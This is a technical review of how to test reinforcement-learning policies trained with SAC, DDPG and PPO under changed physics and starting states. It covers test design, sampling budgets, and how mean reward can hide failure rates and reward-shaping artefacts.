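# Testing SAC, DDPG and PPO policies under changed dynamics and starting states: success rate and reward spread

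## Background: the three algorithms and what can change between training and testing

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes in the robot's current state and outputs an action. Each action receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total future reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Robotics researchers do most of this training in a physics simulator because so many trials would wear out a real robot. After training, engineers freeze the policy and run it, often in conditions that differ from the simulator's. For example, the robot may weigh more than its model, a motor may have weakened, or the task may begin from an unfamiliar posture.

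Research on how trained policies handle changed dynamics and starting states often uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To test a policy trained with one of these algorithms, researchers freeze it, run it many times in a simulator with such changes, and record how often it succeeds and how widely its rewards vary.

### A pole on a cart as a decision process

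The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a control task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and two probability distributions. The initial-state distribution $p(s_0)$ gives the probability of each starting state. The transition function $p(s'\mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

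In *Inverted Pendulum*, a small example from Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated tasks, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. The action is a horizontal force between −3 and 3 newtons. Each step with the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical earns a reward of 1. The attempt ends when the pole tips further than that, or after 1,000 steps. At each reset, the simulator draws small random offsets for the starting positions and velocities from a range that the user can widen. Gymnasium's older *Cart Pole* task allows only two actions, a fixed push to the left or right, so it does not suit DDPG or standard SAC, which work with continuous actions.

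A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one attempt, from the starting state to the time limit or an early end. Its return is the sum of its rewards. For example, the return is 1,000 if the pole stays up throughout and 300 if it falls after 300 steps. Mean reward, the main figure usually reported, is the average return over a set of rollouts.

Training algorithms generally maximise a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 shrinks distant rewards. Test scores are normally undiscounted, and the two can differ greatly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from the first step is about 100 for the pole that stays up and about 95 for the one that falls after 300 steps.

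Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write out the probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ as a product:

$$p(\tau\mid\pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy determines only the middle factor, and the environment determines the other two. Either of those two can change after training while the policy's weights stay fixed.

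### How DDPG, SAC and PPO train a policy

**DDPG.** Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* to extend Q-learning, which had worked on Atari games, to continuous actions. Q-learning learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and then picks the action with the highest value. This is easy with two buttons, but with a continuous force it requires a search at every step, which is too slow. DDPG therefore trains a critic network to learn $Q$ and an actor network, $\mu(s)$, to output a high-valued action directly. The actor is deterministic, so it always produces the same force in the same state.

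While it trains, DDPG adds random noise to the actor's output so that the cart tries forces it otherwise would not. It stores every transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a large memory called a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. For each stored transition the critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q'(s',\mu'(s'))$$

and training reduces the squared gap between $y$ and $Q(s,a)$. The primes mark slow-moving copies of the two networks. Without these copies the critic would chase a target that moves with every update, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many of their environments. The actor's weights then move in whatever direction raises $Q(s,\mu(s))$ on the sampled states. Because old data from earlier versions of the policy remain usable, DDPG is an "off-policy" algorithm.

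**SAC.** The scheme of actor, critic and replay buffer carries over to SAC, but the actor is random: in the usual version the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the algorithm samples an action from it. The objective gains a bonus for randomness,

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action distribution (higher when the policy spreads its choices more widely) and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much entropy is worth relative to reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made $\alpha$ adjust itself during training to hold average entropy near a target. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions.

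Haarnoja and colleagues credited entropy maximisation with making a walking policy robust. They trained a small four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, and it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs without further training. The demonstration included no gait trained without the entropy bonus, so it cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of the robot, the reward or the task.

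**PPO.** Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, took a different route. PPO has no replay buffer. It runs the current policy, collects a batch of fresh data, makes several passes over that batch and then throws it away, which makes it "on-policy". For each action in the batch the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$, the amount by which the outcome beat what a learned value function predicted for that state. Updates raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the rest. Repeated passes over one batch can push the policy too far, so PPO clips the incentive:

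$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If a push of 1 newton turned out well and $\epsilon = 0.2$, making that push up to 1.2 times as likely raises the objective, and going beyond 1.2 adds nothing. If an update has made the good push half as likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so making the push more likely again still raises the objective. On seven simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. A very negative score on one task, the running "half cheetah", pulled the second average below zero.

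**Actions at test time.** All three algorithms explore with random actions during training, and a tester has to decide whether to keep that randomness. Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG by switching off the added noise and running the actor alone. For SAC, the convention is to take the mean of the Gaussian instead of a sample. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports that the mean action generally gives a higher return, though training also rewarded entropy, so the mean may not be the best action for return alone. The convention for PPO is less settled. The original experiments scored it on the last 100 episodes of each training run, while Haarnoja and colleagues turned its noise off when they compared it with SAC. Two PPO scores from the same simulator may therefore come from different behaviour, and a paper on perturbed testing needs to specify which rule it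 used.

### Changes in dynamics and in starting states

The vector $\theta$ holds the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and motor strength, so the dynamics are written $p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$. This notation follows *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026). Papers on the algorithms often use $\theta$ for the network's weights instead. Motor strength belongs in $\theta$ because the action is only a command, and a worn motor turns the same command into a smaller force. The nominal setting is the simulator's default $\theta$ and default starting states.

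A **dynamics shift** is a difference between training and testing in the distribution of $\theta$, such as a doubling of the pole's mass, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. An **initial-state shift** is a difference in $p(s_0)$, such as when every training rollout starts with the pole nearly upright but the test starts with it leaning at 8 degrees.

Changed dynamics and changed starting states are easy to confuse, because a heavier pole will soon reach angles and speeds that training rarely produced. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which part of the process generates the difference. Only the state at reset counts as an initial state, so unfamiliar states later in a rollout are treated as a consequence of the changed dynamics.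 The scheme separates both shifts from changes in what the sensors report, in how rewards arise, and in how hardware or software turns the trained weights into actions (lower numerical precision, for instance). Switching SAC from sampled to mean actions looks like a shift of this last kind, since it alters the distribution of actions without changing the weights. The nominal and perturbed scores should therefore use the same action rule, or the gap between them will reflect two changes.

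**Domain randomisation** is training on values of $\theta$ redrawn at random, usually at every episode. The policy then maximises an average over simulators:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_{\text{train}}(\theta)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\theta)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to pictures, giving simulated scenes random textures so that an object detector would also work on real camera images. Peng and colleagues applied it to physics. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck, using a variant of DDPG, and randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint and the friction of the puck. The simulator drew most of them once per episode, but redrew the delay between actions and the sensor noise at every step.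 The policy did not receive $\theta$ as an input, though the critic did during training. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that the objective is an average, usually over uniformly drawn parameters, so a policy can score well while doing badly in some simulators.

The training support is the range of values that training could produce. In the narrowest randomisation that Hamed and colleagues used, the simulator multiplied mass by a factor between 0.85 and 1.15, so a test at 1.10 lies inside the support and a test at 1.30 lies outside it. Without randomisation, the support is a single mass, and any other mass lies outside it. Starting states have a separate support, so a policy can train on many masses but only one starting posture.

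### Sources of randomness in a reported number

Run the same test twice and the mean reward will usually differ. Several kinds of chance feed into it, each on its own timescale.

| Source | When a new value enters | In the pole task |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Once per training run | Initial network weights, exploration noise, the order of training data |
| Test environment | Once per tested value of $\theta$ | The mass of the pole, the friction, the strength of the motor |
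| Starting state | Once per rollout | The offsets of cart and pole at reset |
| Action noise | At every step | The deviation of the force from the policy's mean, if the tester leaves sampling on |

Some simulators also add sensor noise or random disturbances at every step. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes between noise within a rollout, the starting state drawn once per episode, and parameters that stay fixed for a whole environment.

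The training seed takes the most computation to sample, since each new value requires a full training run, and it can change the results greatly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies on the half-cheetah task with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, varying only the seed. They split the ten into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly in a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used 100 seeds for each of 59 tasks. On one of them, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. Their measure averages the returns of all episodes during training, so it describes how reliably the algorithm learns, not how a finished policy behaves under changed physics.

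A seed also controls several separate sources of randomness, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources one at a time. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studied the variation that remains after training, when one finished agent plays the same Atari game repeatedly. More rollouts of one policy give a better estimate of this second kind of variation, but no information about what another seed would have produced.

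Hamed and colleagues trained six seeds per configuration and kept the best run. They then tested that policy in 15 fixed environments for each kind of test, averaging ten episodes in each. Their box plots therefore show variation between test environments. Averaging smoothed out most of the variation between rollouts, and keeping only the best run removed the variation between seeds and biased the results in the policy's favour.

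### Why training return long served as the score

Supervised learning models are routinely tested on data held back from training, but deep reinforcement learning had no equivalent practice for years. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers concentrated on training because getting a simulated robot to walk at all was an achievement. Schulman and colleagues scored PPO on the average return over the last 100 episodes of each training run. Henderson and colleagues, who criticized the field's practices, also used the last 100 training trajectories when they compared network designs. Such episodes can come from several successive versions of the policy, with exploration noise still on.

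The DDPG and SAC papers ran separate evaluation rollouts without the noise. In their simulated benchmarks, though, these rollouts used the training simulator, with the same masses and the same distribution of starting states. Zhao and colleagues observe that scoring a policy on training conditions assumes $p_{\text{train}}(\theta) = p_{\text{test}}(\theta)$. That assumption can be reasonable for an Atari game, where the simulator is the task, but for a robot it ignores the problem that conditions can change after training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, relying on it led to the wrong choice of algorithm.

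## Building the test: which changes, how large, and how many rollouts

A tester who stops assuming that training and testing conditions match has to decide which conditions to test. The procedure itself is short:

1. Freeze the policy, including any running averages that rescale its observations, and fix the rule for choosing actions.
2. Choose which part of the task to change.
3. Choose how far to change it.
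4. Draw a list of test conditions once and save it with its random seeds. Include the nominal setting as a reference.
5. Run every policy on the whole list.
6. For each rollout, record the return, whether the policy met the goal, and why the rollout ended.

In *SmallSatSim*, Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues (2026) tested PPO and SAC policies for a small free-flying spacecraft on a fixed suite of 401 rollouts. One rollout used the nominal setting. The other 400 came in blocks of 100, with random starting states, varied thrust, external disturbances, or a combination of these. They trained each algorithm with and without randomisation, using five seeds for each, and tested all 20 resulting policies on the same scenarios.

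All policies should share the same list of test cases. Otherwise, one policy might draw heavier robots than another, and the comparison would partly reflect that difference. A shared list also lets the tester compare outcomes case by case. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) did this for fourteen pretrained robot policies on 8,000 pairs of cases, each with an undisturbed task and the same task with a change partway through. One policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% success to 66.9%. It could have lost 13.4% of the cases and gained none, or lost 20% and gained 6.6%, and the tester needs the paired records to know which. Some rollouts counted towards the success rate even though they never reached the event that should have triggered the change, so the tester should also record whether the change took effect.

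The reason a rollout ended is easy to record during the test but hard to reconstruct later. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, labelled every rollout of a scripted pick-and-place controller as a success, a missed grasp, a dropped object, a collision or a timeout. Across 20,000 tests on one arm, timeouts made up 38.1% of the failures and collisions 20.4%, and a factory would treat the two very differently. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, count a rollout as a failure if the policy misses the goal or exceeds a safety limit. They combine the two criteria because a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each rollout immediately.

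### Which part of the task to change

Wibowo and colleagues' scheme has five components. The researchers changed one component at a time in a gridworld, a simple task in which an agent moves between squares to reach a target. The last column gives comparable changes for the pole on a cart.

| Component | Change in the gridworld | Comparable change for the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | The pole starts at 8 degrees |
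| Dynamics | Obstacles move one square per step | The pole is heavier |
| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one square | The angle sensor reads one degree too high |
| Policy implementation | The software rounds the network's outputs to coarse steps | The same weights run at lower precision |
| Reward | Moves, collisions and the target earn different amounts | Only angles below 5 degrees earn a reward |

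The agents in the gridworld kept learning after each change, so Wibowo and colleagues measured adaptation rather than the performance of a frozen policy. Their scores still show how much results can depend on which component of the environment changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Q-learning method DQN scored 0.84 after the change in dynamics and PPO scored 0.39. After the change in starting position, PPO scored 0.57 and DQN 0.45. A test that changed only one component would therefore have favoured the algorithm that suited that change, although several of the differences between algorithms were small compared with the variation between runs.

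*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) also classifies tests of a trained policy by which part of the decision process varies. Its categories cover rewards, observations, dynamics and the policy, but not starting states, so they are less useful here.

There is little reason to change the reward function when testing a frozen policy. The policy normally does not receive the reward as an input, so a new reward function changes its score but not its behaviour. A heavier robot may well earn less reward because it moves more slowly, but the reward formula should stay the same.

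The boundary between initial state and dynamics depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues treat a road layout as part of the initial state and body mass as part of the dynamics, although both stay fixed after reset. For the pole, the boundary is clear because its state contains only positions and velocities.

Changes also differ in how long they act. A good policy may recover from a new starting state within a second, while a heavier pole affects every step of the rollout in the same way. Noise changes from step to step, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Wibowo and colleagues classify noise added to the chosen action as a dynamics shift, since the same command then leads to different next states, while GS and colleagues list changed dynamics separately from sensor noise and action noise. But action noise is a poor substitute for a worn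 motor, which weakens every command. A rollout of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 draws of action noise but only one value of motor strength, so a policy can pass many noisy rollouts without ever being tested with a weak motor.

The same nominal level of action noise can disturb a policy that often uses full force differently from one that uses moderate force. In *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated muscle-driven bodies, actions lie between −1 and 1, and the simulator clips any noisy action to that range. If a policy already commands 1, the noise can only reduce the command.

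### How far to change it

Hamed and colleagues published one of the clearest sets of ranges. They multiplied five physical properties of simulated robots by random factors, where a factor of 1 gives the nominal value. They defined two tests and four widths of domain randomisation. The narrow training ranges are the same as those of the near-nominal test.

| Test or training | Mass | Damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
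|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-nominal test and narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 and 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 and 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 and 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 and 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 and 1.05–1.15 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
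| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

Training without randomisation covers neither test, except at the nominal point. Narrow training covers all of the near-nominal test but none of the shifted test. Broad and extensive training cover both, although Hamed and colleagues found that wider coverage did not reliably raise the score.

Moderate training covers the shifted test only partly, and "partly" is more generous than it sounds. Its mass range overlaps one third of the shifted mass range. The overlaps for damping, motor strength, friction and length are 3/7, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. If the simulator draws the five factors independently and uniformly, the chance that all five fall inside the moderate ranges is

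$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac37\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{84}$$

Hamed and colleagues drew 15 environments for each test. On this calculation, there is about an 84% chance that all 15 shifted environments have at least one property outside the moderate training ranges. Reporting the overlap for each parameter separately can therefore make the test conditions seem much more familiar to the policy than they are.

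Checking each parameter against its own range can also miss unfamiliar combinations. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which some training simulators vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 uses two familiar values that never occurred together in training. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation and separates it from extrapolation, in which at least one value lies outside its training range. Randomising each parameter independently during training avoids this gap, since any combination can then occur.

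The draws can also be uniform on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. A linear draw of damping between 0.5 and 2.0 times its nominal value exceeds the nominal value two thirds of the time, although halving and doubling are equally large changes as ratios. Kim drew friction and mass uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal ratios equal weight.

The sizes of changes are harder to compare when they affect different components. Wibowo and colleagues retabulated results from *Robust Gymnasium*, a 2025 benchmark, for a PPO policy on the half-cheetah task. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return from 5,751 to 901 when it affected observations, and to 3,790 when it affected actions. They caution that equal standard deviations may not be equally strong changes, so these figures don't establish that PPO tolerates action errors better than sensor errors.

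A range can also be too wide to be useful. *GEM* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, scaled the masses of simulated robots at test time. On a maze task with rare rewards, every method's score dropped to nearly zero, including the simple baseline's, and the paper treats that result as uninformative about the methods. A test is also uninformative if the changes are so mild that every policy succeeds.

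### Sweeps, grids, random draws and worst-case search

The design that needs the fewest settings is a one-at-a-time sweep, which changes one parameter and leaves the others at their nominal values. For five parameters with ten values each, it needs 50 settings and produces five curves that are easy to read. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) used a coarser version with eight conditions, including gravity at 110% of normal, pushes of 5 and 10 newtons to the torso, and several levels of sensor and action noise.

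Sweeps that vary one parameter at a time miss interactions between parameters. The acceleration produced by a full motor command is roughly proportional to motor strength divided by mass. At the edges of the shifted test, a robot with 1.30 times the mass keeps 77% of its nominal acceleration, and one with 0.70 times the motor strength keeps 70%. A robot with both changes keeps 54%. A policy that needs 60% of nominal acceleration would therefore pass both sweeps but fail when the two changes occurred together.

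Testing over a grid of two parameters would catch this failure. A heatmap can show the results, with mass on one axis, motor strength on the other and success rate as the colour. GS and colleagues do the same for noise, running a policy over a dense grid of sensor-noise and action-noise levels. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran single-parameter sweeps and then changed two parameters at once. Five parameters have ten possible pairs, so a full set of ten-by-ten heatmaps takes 1,000 settings. These heatmaps can still miss failures that need three simultaneous changes.

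The full grid has $10^5$ = 100,000 settings. With ten rollouts per setting and 1,000 steps per rollout, each policy requires a million rollouts, or a billion simulation steps. An experiment with three algorithms, five training ranges and six seeds has 90 policies, so it takes 90 billion steps per task.

Whether this is practical now depends heavily on the simulator. Schwartz and colleagues measured about 4,500 steps per second with a single copy of their simplest spacecraft simulator, and 10.9 million per second with 4,096 copies running in parallel on one graphics processor. A billion steps would take about 62 hours at the first speed and about 92 seconds at the second. That simulator leaves out contact between bodies, so simulating a walking robot would be slower. Each added parameter also multiplies the running time by ten, so testing eight parameters would take more than 25 hours per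 policy even at the faster speed.

Drawing all parameters at random together lets the tester choose any number of settings. This estimates average performance over the chosen ranges well, but it rarely tests combinations of extreme values. If mass and motor strength are drawn independently and uniformly, only one draw in 100 on average has mass in the top tenth of its range and motor strength in the bottom tenth. Fifteen draws have about a 14% chance of including such a case.

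Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly by dividing each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and drawing once from each slice. Kim described a grasping task with eight parameters, sampled the continuous ones this way, and ran 10,000 rollouts for one arm. A second round of 10,000 concentrated on regions where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%, to locate the boundary between success and failure. The success rate was 33.3% in the first round, 63.9% in the second and 48.6% overall. The overall figure depends on how Kim divided the rollouts between the two rounds, so it isn't the success rate for either the original ranges or the boundary region. Adaptive sampling is a good way to map failures, but a success rate for the whole range has to come from the first round or from reweighted data.

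Worst-case search gives up on the average and looks for the setting with the lowest expected return:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi,\theta\Big]$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of settings the tester allows. Herremans and colleagues define robustness with a similar minimum, but they take it over a set of possible transition functions and use discounted rewards. In control engineering, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes methods that check controllers against adversarial counterexamples, such as the worst mismatch between the model and the real machine.

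Searching for failures helps most when they are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a second model to predict which initial conditions would make an agent fail. The model learned partly from weaker agents, which fail more often and so provide more examples. Searching with it took 198 times fewer samples than random testing to find failures in simulated driving, and 3,100 times fewer in humanoid locomotion. Random testing sometimes took more computation to find one failure than training the agent did.

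The worst setting a search finds may still be milder than the worst one that exists. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested policies against learned adversaries, which are separate networks trained to disrupt them. A full grid over the adversaries' training settings found attacks at least as strong as any found by random search with 7, 14, 28 or 56 configurations, though random search came closer as it tried more configurations. These searches varied the adversaries' settings rather than masses or friction coefficients, but the same caution applies to physical parameters.

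A worst case also doesn't show how often the failure will occur. The search may find a different weak point for each policy, so the policies no longer share one test list. A reasonable remedy is to pool the settings found for all the policies and run every policy on the whole pool. These runs need new random seeds because the search picks the lowest of many noisy averages, which will be low partly by chance.

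All these designs vary parameters that the simulator lets users set. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) replaced the physics engine, the software that computes motion and contact. They ran each trained model 100 times in every engine available for its task. Changing the engine can show whether a policy depends on one engine's approximations, which varying mass or friction would not test, but it doesn't identify which difference between the engines caused a failure.

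### Dividing the rollouts

If the policy and simulator are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every rollout is identical, so repeating it adds no information. Schwartz and colleagues therefore needed only one nominal rollout per policy.

When starting states or noise do vary, the tester has to divide the budget between more environments and more rollouts in each. If the $m$ environments come from independent random draws, with $n$ rollouts in each, the variance of the overall average is

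$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance between environments and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between rollouts within one environment. Hamed and colleagues used 15 environments with ten rollouts each. If the two variances are equal, using the same 150 rollouts in 150 different environments would make the variance of the overall average 5.5 times smaller. The price is that a single rollout says little about any particular environment, and Hamed and colleagues wanted to plot the environments separately. The total number of rollouts depends on how small a difference in success rate the tester wants to detect.

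### Who chooses the ranges

The main objection to perturbed testing is that the tester's choice of ranges largely determines the result. The overall score is an average over test conditions, weighted by how often the tester includes each one. Suppose policy A succeeds in 98% of rollouts near the nominal setting and 50% far from it, while policy B succeeds in 90% and 80%. Policy A has the higher average success rate if more than about 79% of the test conditions lie near nominal, and otherwise policy B does.

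The choice of which parameter to change can affect whether a test shows a difference in robustness. *PiHand* (2026) compared three methods for training a simulated hand to handle objects. Changes in surface friction affected all three similarly, so a test of friction alone would have shown almost no difference. At four times the nominal mass, the paper's own method lost 11.7% of its nominal success rate, while the two alternatives lost 52.8% and 67.2%. The comparison used one training seed, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

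Schwartz and colleagues also tested a conventional, model-based controller under six kinds of disturbance and thruster fault. It succeeded in all 100 trials under each of five conditions, but in only 45 of 100 when a thruster stuck on. A test without that condition would have shown no failures. In Kim's study, one arm reached 74.3% success and the other 33.3%, but the test of the better arm left out four properties, including friction and object size. Kim gives this omission as one reason for the gap, because the missing properties were among the strongest predictors of failure for the other arm.

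Reporting the whole curve of success against shift size answers part of the objection, because readers can see where two policies' curves cross and focus on the range that matters for their own robot. But the curve covers only the parameter that the tester chose to vary. On one task, Herremans and colleagues reused the torso mass and friction changes from an earlier paper so that they could not pick parameters that suited their method. Those parameters may still not be the ones that vary most on a real robot.

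Hardware measurements justify the test ranges better. An engineer can weigh the robot with and without its payload, measure the strength of new and worn motors, and set the ranges accordingly. Real rollouts can help estimate properties that are hard to measure directly. Wibowo and colleagues describe a 2021 rotary pendulum experiment by Muratore and colleagues that used data from the real device to update the estimated distribution of the simulator's physical parameters between rounds of training. The same kind of estimate could set the limits of a test, but it would describe the machine in its current condition, so a tester who expects wear, repairs or heavier loads would still have to widen the range by judgement.

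## How a mean reward can hide failures

Testers usually average the returns from all their rollouts. Suppose two new, invented policies control the same simulated robot. Policy A returns about 800 in every rollout, with a standard deviation of 20. Policy B returns 1,000 in 80% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, when the robot falls at the start. Both have a mean reward of 800. Running more rollouts wouldn't help distinguish them by their means, because it would only bring both averages closer to 800.

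If a fraction $p$ of rollouts succeed with an average return of $\mu_S$, and the failures average $\mu_F$, then

$$\text{mean reward} = p\,\mu_S + (1-p)\,\mu_F$$

For policy B this gives 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800. Many other combinations give 800 too:

| Success rate | Average return of successes, if failures return 0 | Average return of successes, if failures return 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 800 |
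| 90% | 889 | 833 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 875 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,100 |

A policy that fails half the time can have the same mean reward as one that never fails, if its successful rollouts earn enough. The same ambiguity arises in tests with changed dynamics. If a heavier body cuts mean reward from 1,000 to 800, the robot may be walking a fifth slower in every rollout or falling over in a fifth of them.

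Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) make the same point in *Beyond Expected Return* with an imaginary cooking robot. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while another makes a plainer breakfast every day, and their expected returns are equal. They propose subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean, but they measure spread by the median distance from the median. This is zero for policy B because more than half of its returns are identical, so B would look steadier than A.

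The rollouts in an average can also come from several training seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots many training runs of one algorithm, with a mean return of about −425. It describes most of the resulting agents as scoring about −450 and some as scoring −250, so hardly any agent performs like the average. For PPO, Tanaka and Mahmood found roughly bell-shaped distributions over seeds on some tasks and skewed or two-peaked ones on others. An average of 800 over five seeds might mean that every policy sometimes fails, or that four always succeed and one never does. In the second case, the engineer can discard the bad policy.

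A rearrangement of the formula gives the effect of failures on the mean:

$$\text{mean reward} = \mu_F + p\,(\mu_S-\mu_F)$$

Raising the success rate by one percentage point changes the mean reward by a hundredth of $\mu_S-\mu_F$, the gap between the mean rewards of successful and failed episodes. For policy B the gap is 1,000, so one point changes the mean by 10. With some reward functions the gap is so small that failures barely affect the mean. With others it is negative, so the mean rises as the policy fails more often.

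### Rewards for partial progress

A robot arm rewarded only for opening a door might never open it by chance during training, and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to the goal, such as moving the gripper towards the handle.

Suppose a rollout lasts 500 steps, and an arm earns 5 per step while gripping the handle and 10 per step once the door is open. An arm that grips the handle after 50 steps and never opens the door earns 450 × 5 = 2,250. Another arm takes 250 steps to grip the handle, holds it for 50 more and then opens the door, which earns 50 × 5 + 200 × 10 = 2,250. The two returns are equal, although only the second arm opened the door.

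*Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, has a separate success measure for each task because a mean reward can hide failures. The measure usually depends on how close the object ends up to its goal. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that on the benchmark's door-opening task, the method with the highest return had a relatively low success rate. The paper attributes this to the imprecise reward, which lets a policy collect return without finishing the task.

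Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for reward shaping in 19 published studies of self-driving cars and found it in 13. Typical examples were rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. They then compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the car that crashes the higher return. They recommend defining the true reward separately from the shaping and reporting both returns.

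A reward can also leave out part of the goal. GS and colleagues tested policies on a navigation task with hazards, using 10,000 rollouts per condition. With mild action noise, the PPO policy had a mean reward of 26.45 and failed in 10.9% of rollouts. A policy trained with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, plus a penalty for unsafe behaviour, had a lower mean of 21.72 but failed in 3.1%. Without noise, all of the PPO policy's failures were safety violations, which the task reward did not count. GS and colleagues trained one seed per algorithm, so the comparison is little evidence about PPO in general, but a client who cares about safety would rank these two policies in the wrong order by using mean reward.

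### Early termination

Many simulators end a rollout when the robot falls or leaves its track. Ending early lowers the return if the remaining rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

When each step earns a positive reward, a policy that falls misses the reward from the remaining steps, so failures lower the mean, though perhaps not by much. In *Inverted Pendulum*, where the maximum return is 1,000, a mean of 950 could come from a policy that drops the pole at step 950 every time, or from one that keeps it up in 95% of rollouts and drops it almost immediately in the rest.

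When every step has a negative reward and a fall ends the rollout, a policy that falls more often can have a higher mean reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −2. A complete rollout of 1,000 steps returns −2,000, and a fall after 100 steps returns −200. A policy that succeeds in 90% of rollouts then has a mean of −1,820, while one that succeeds in 50% has a higher mean of −1,100.

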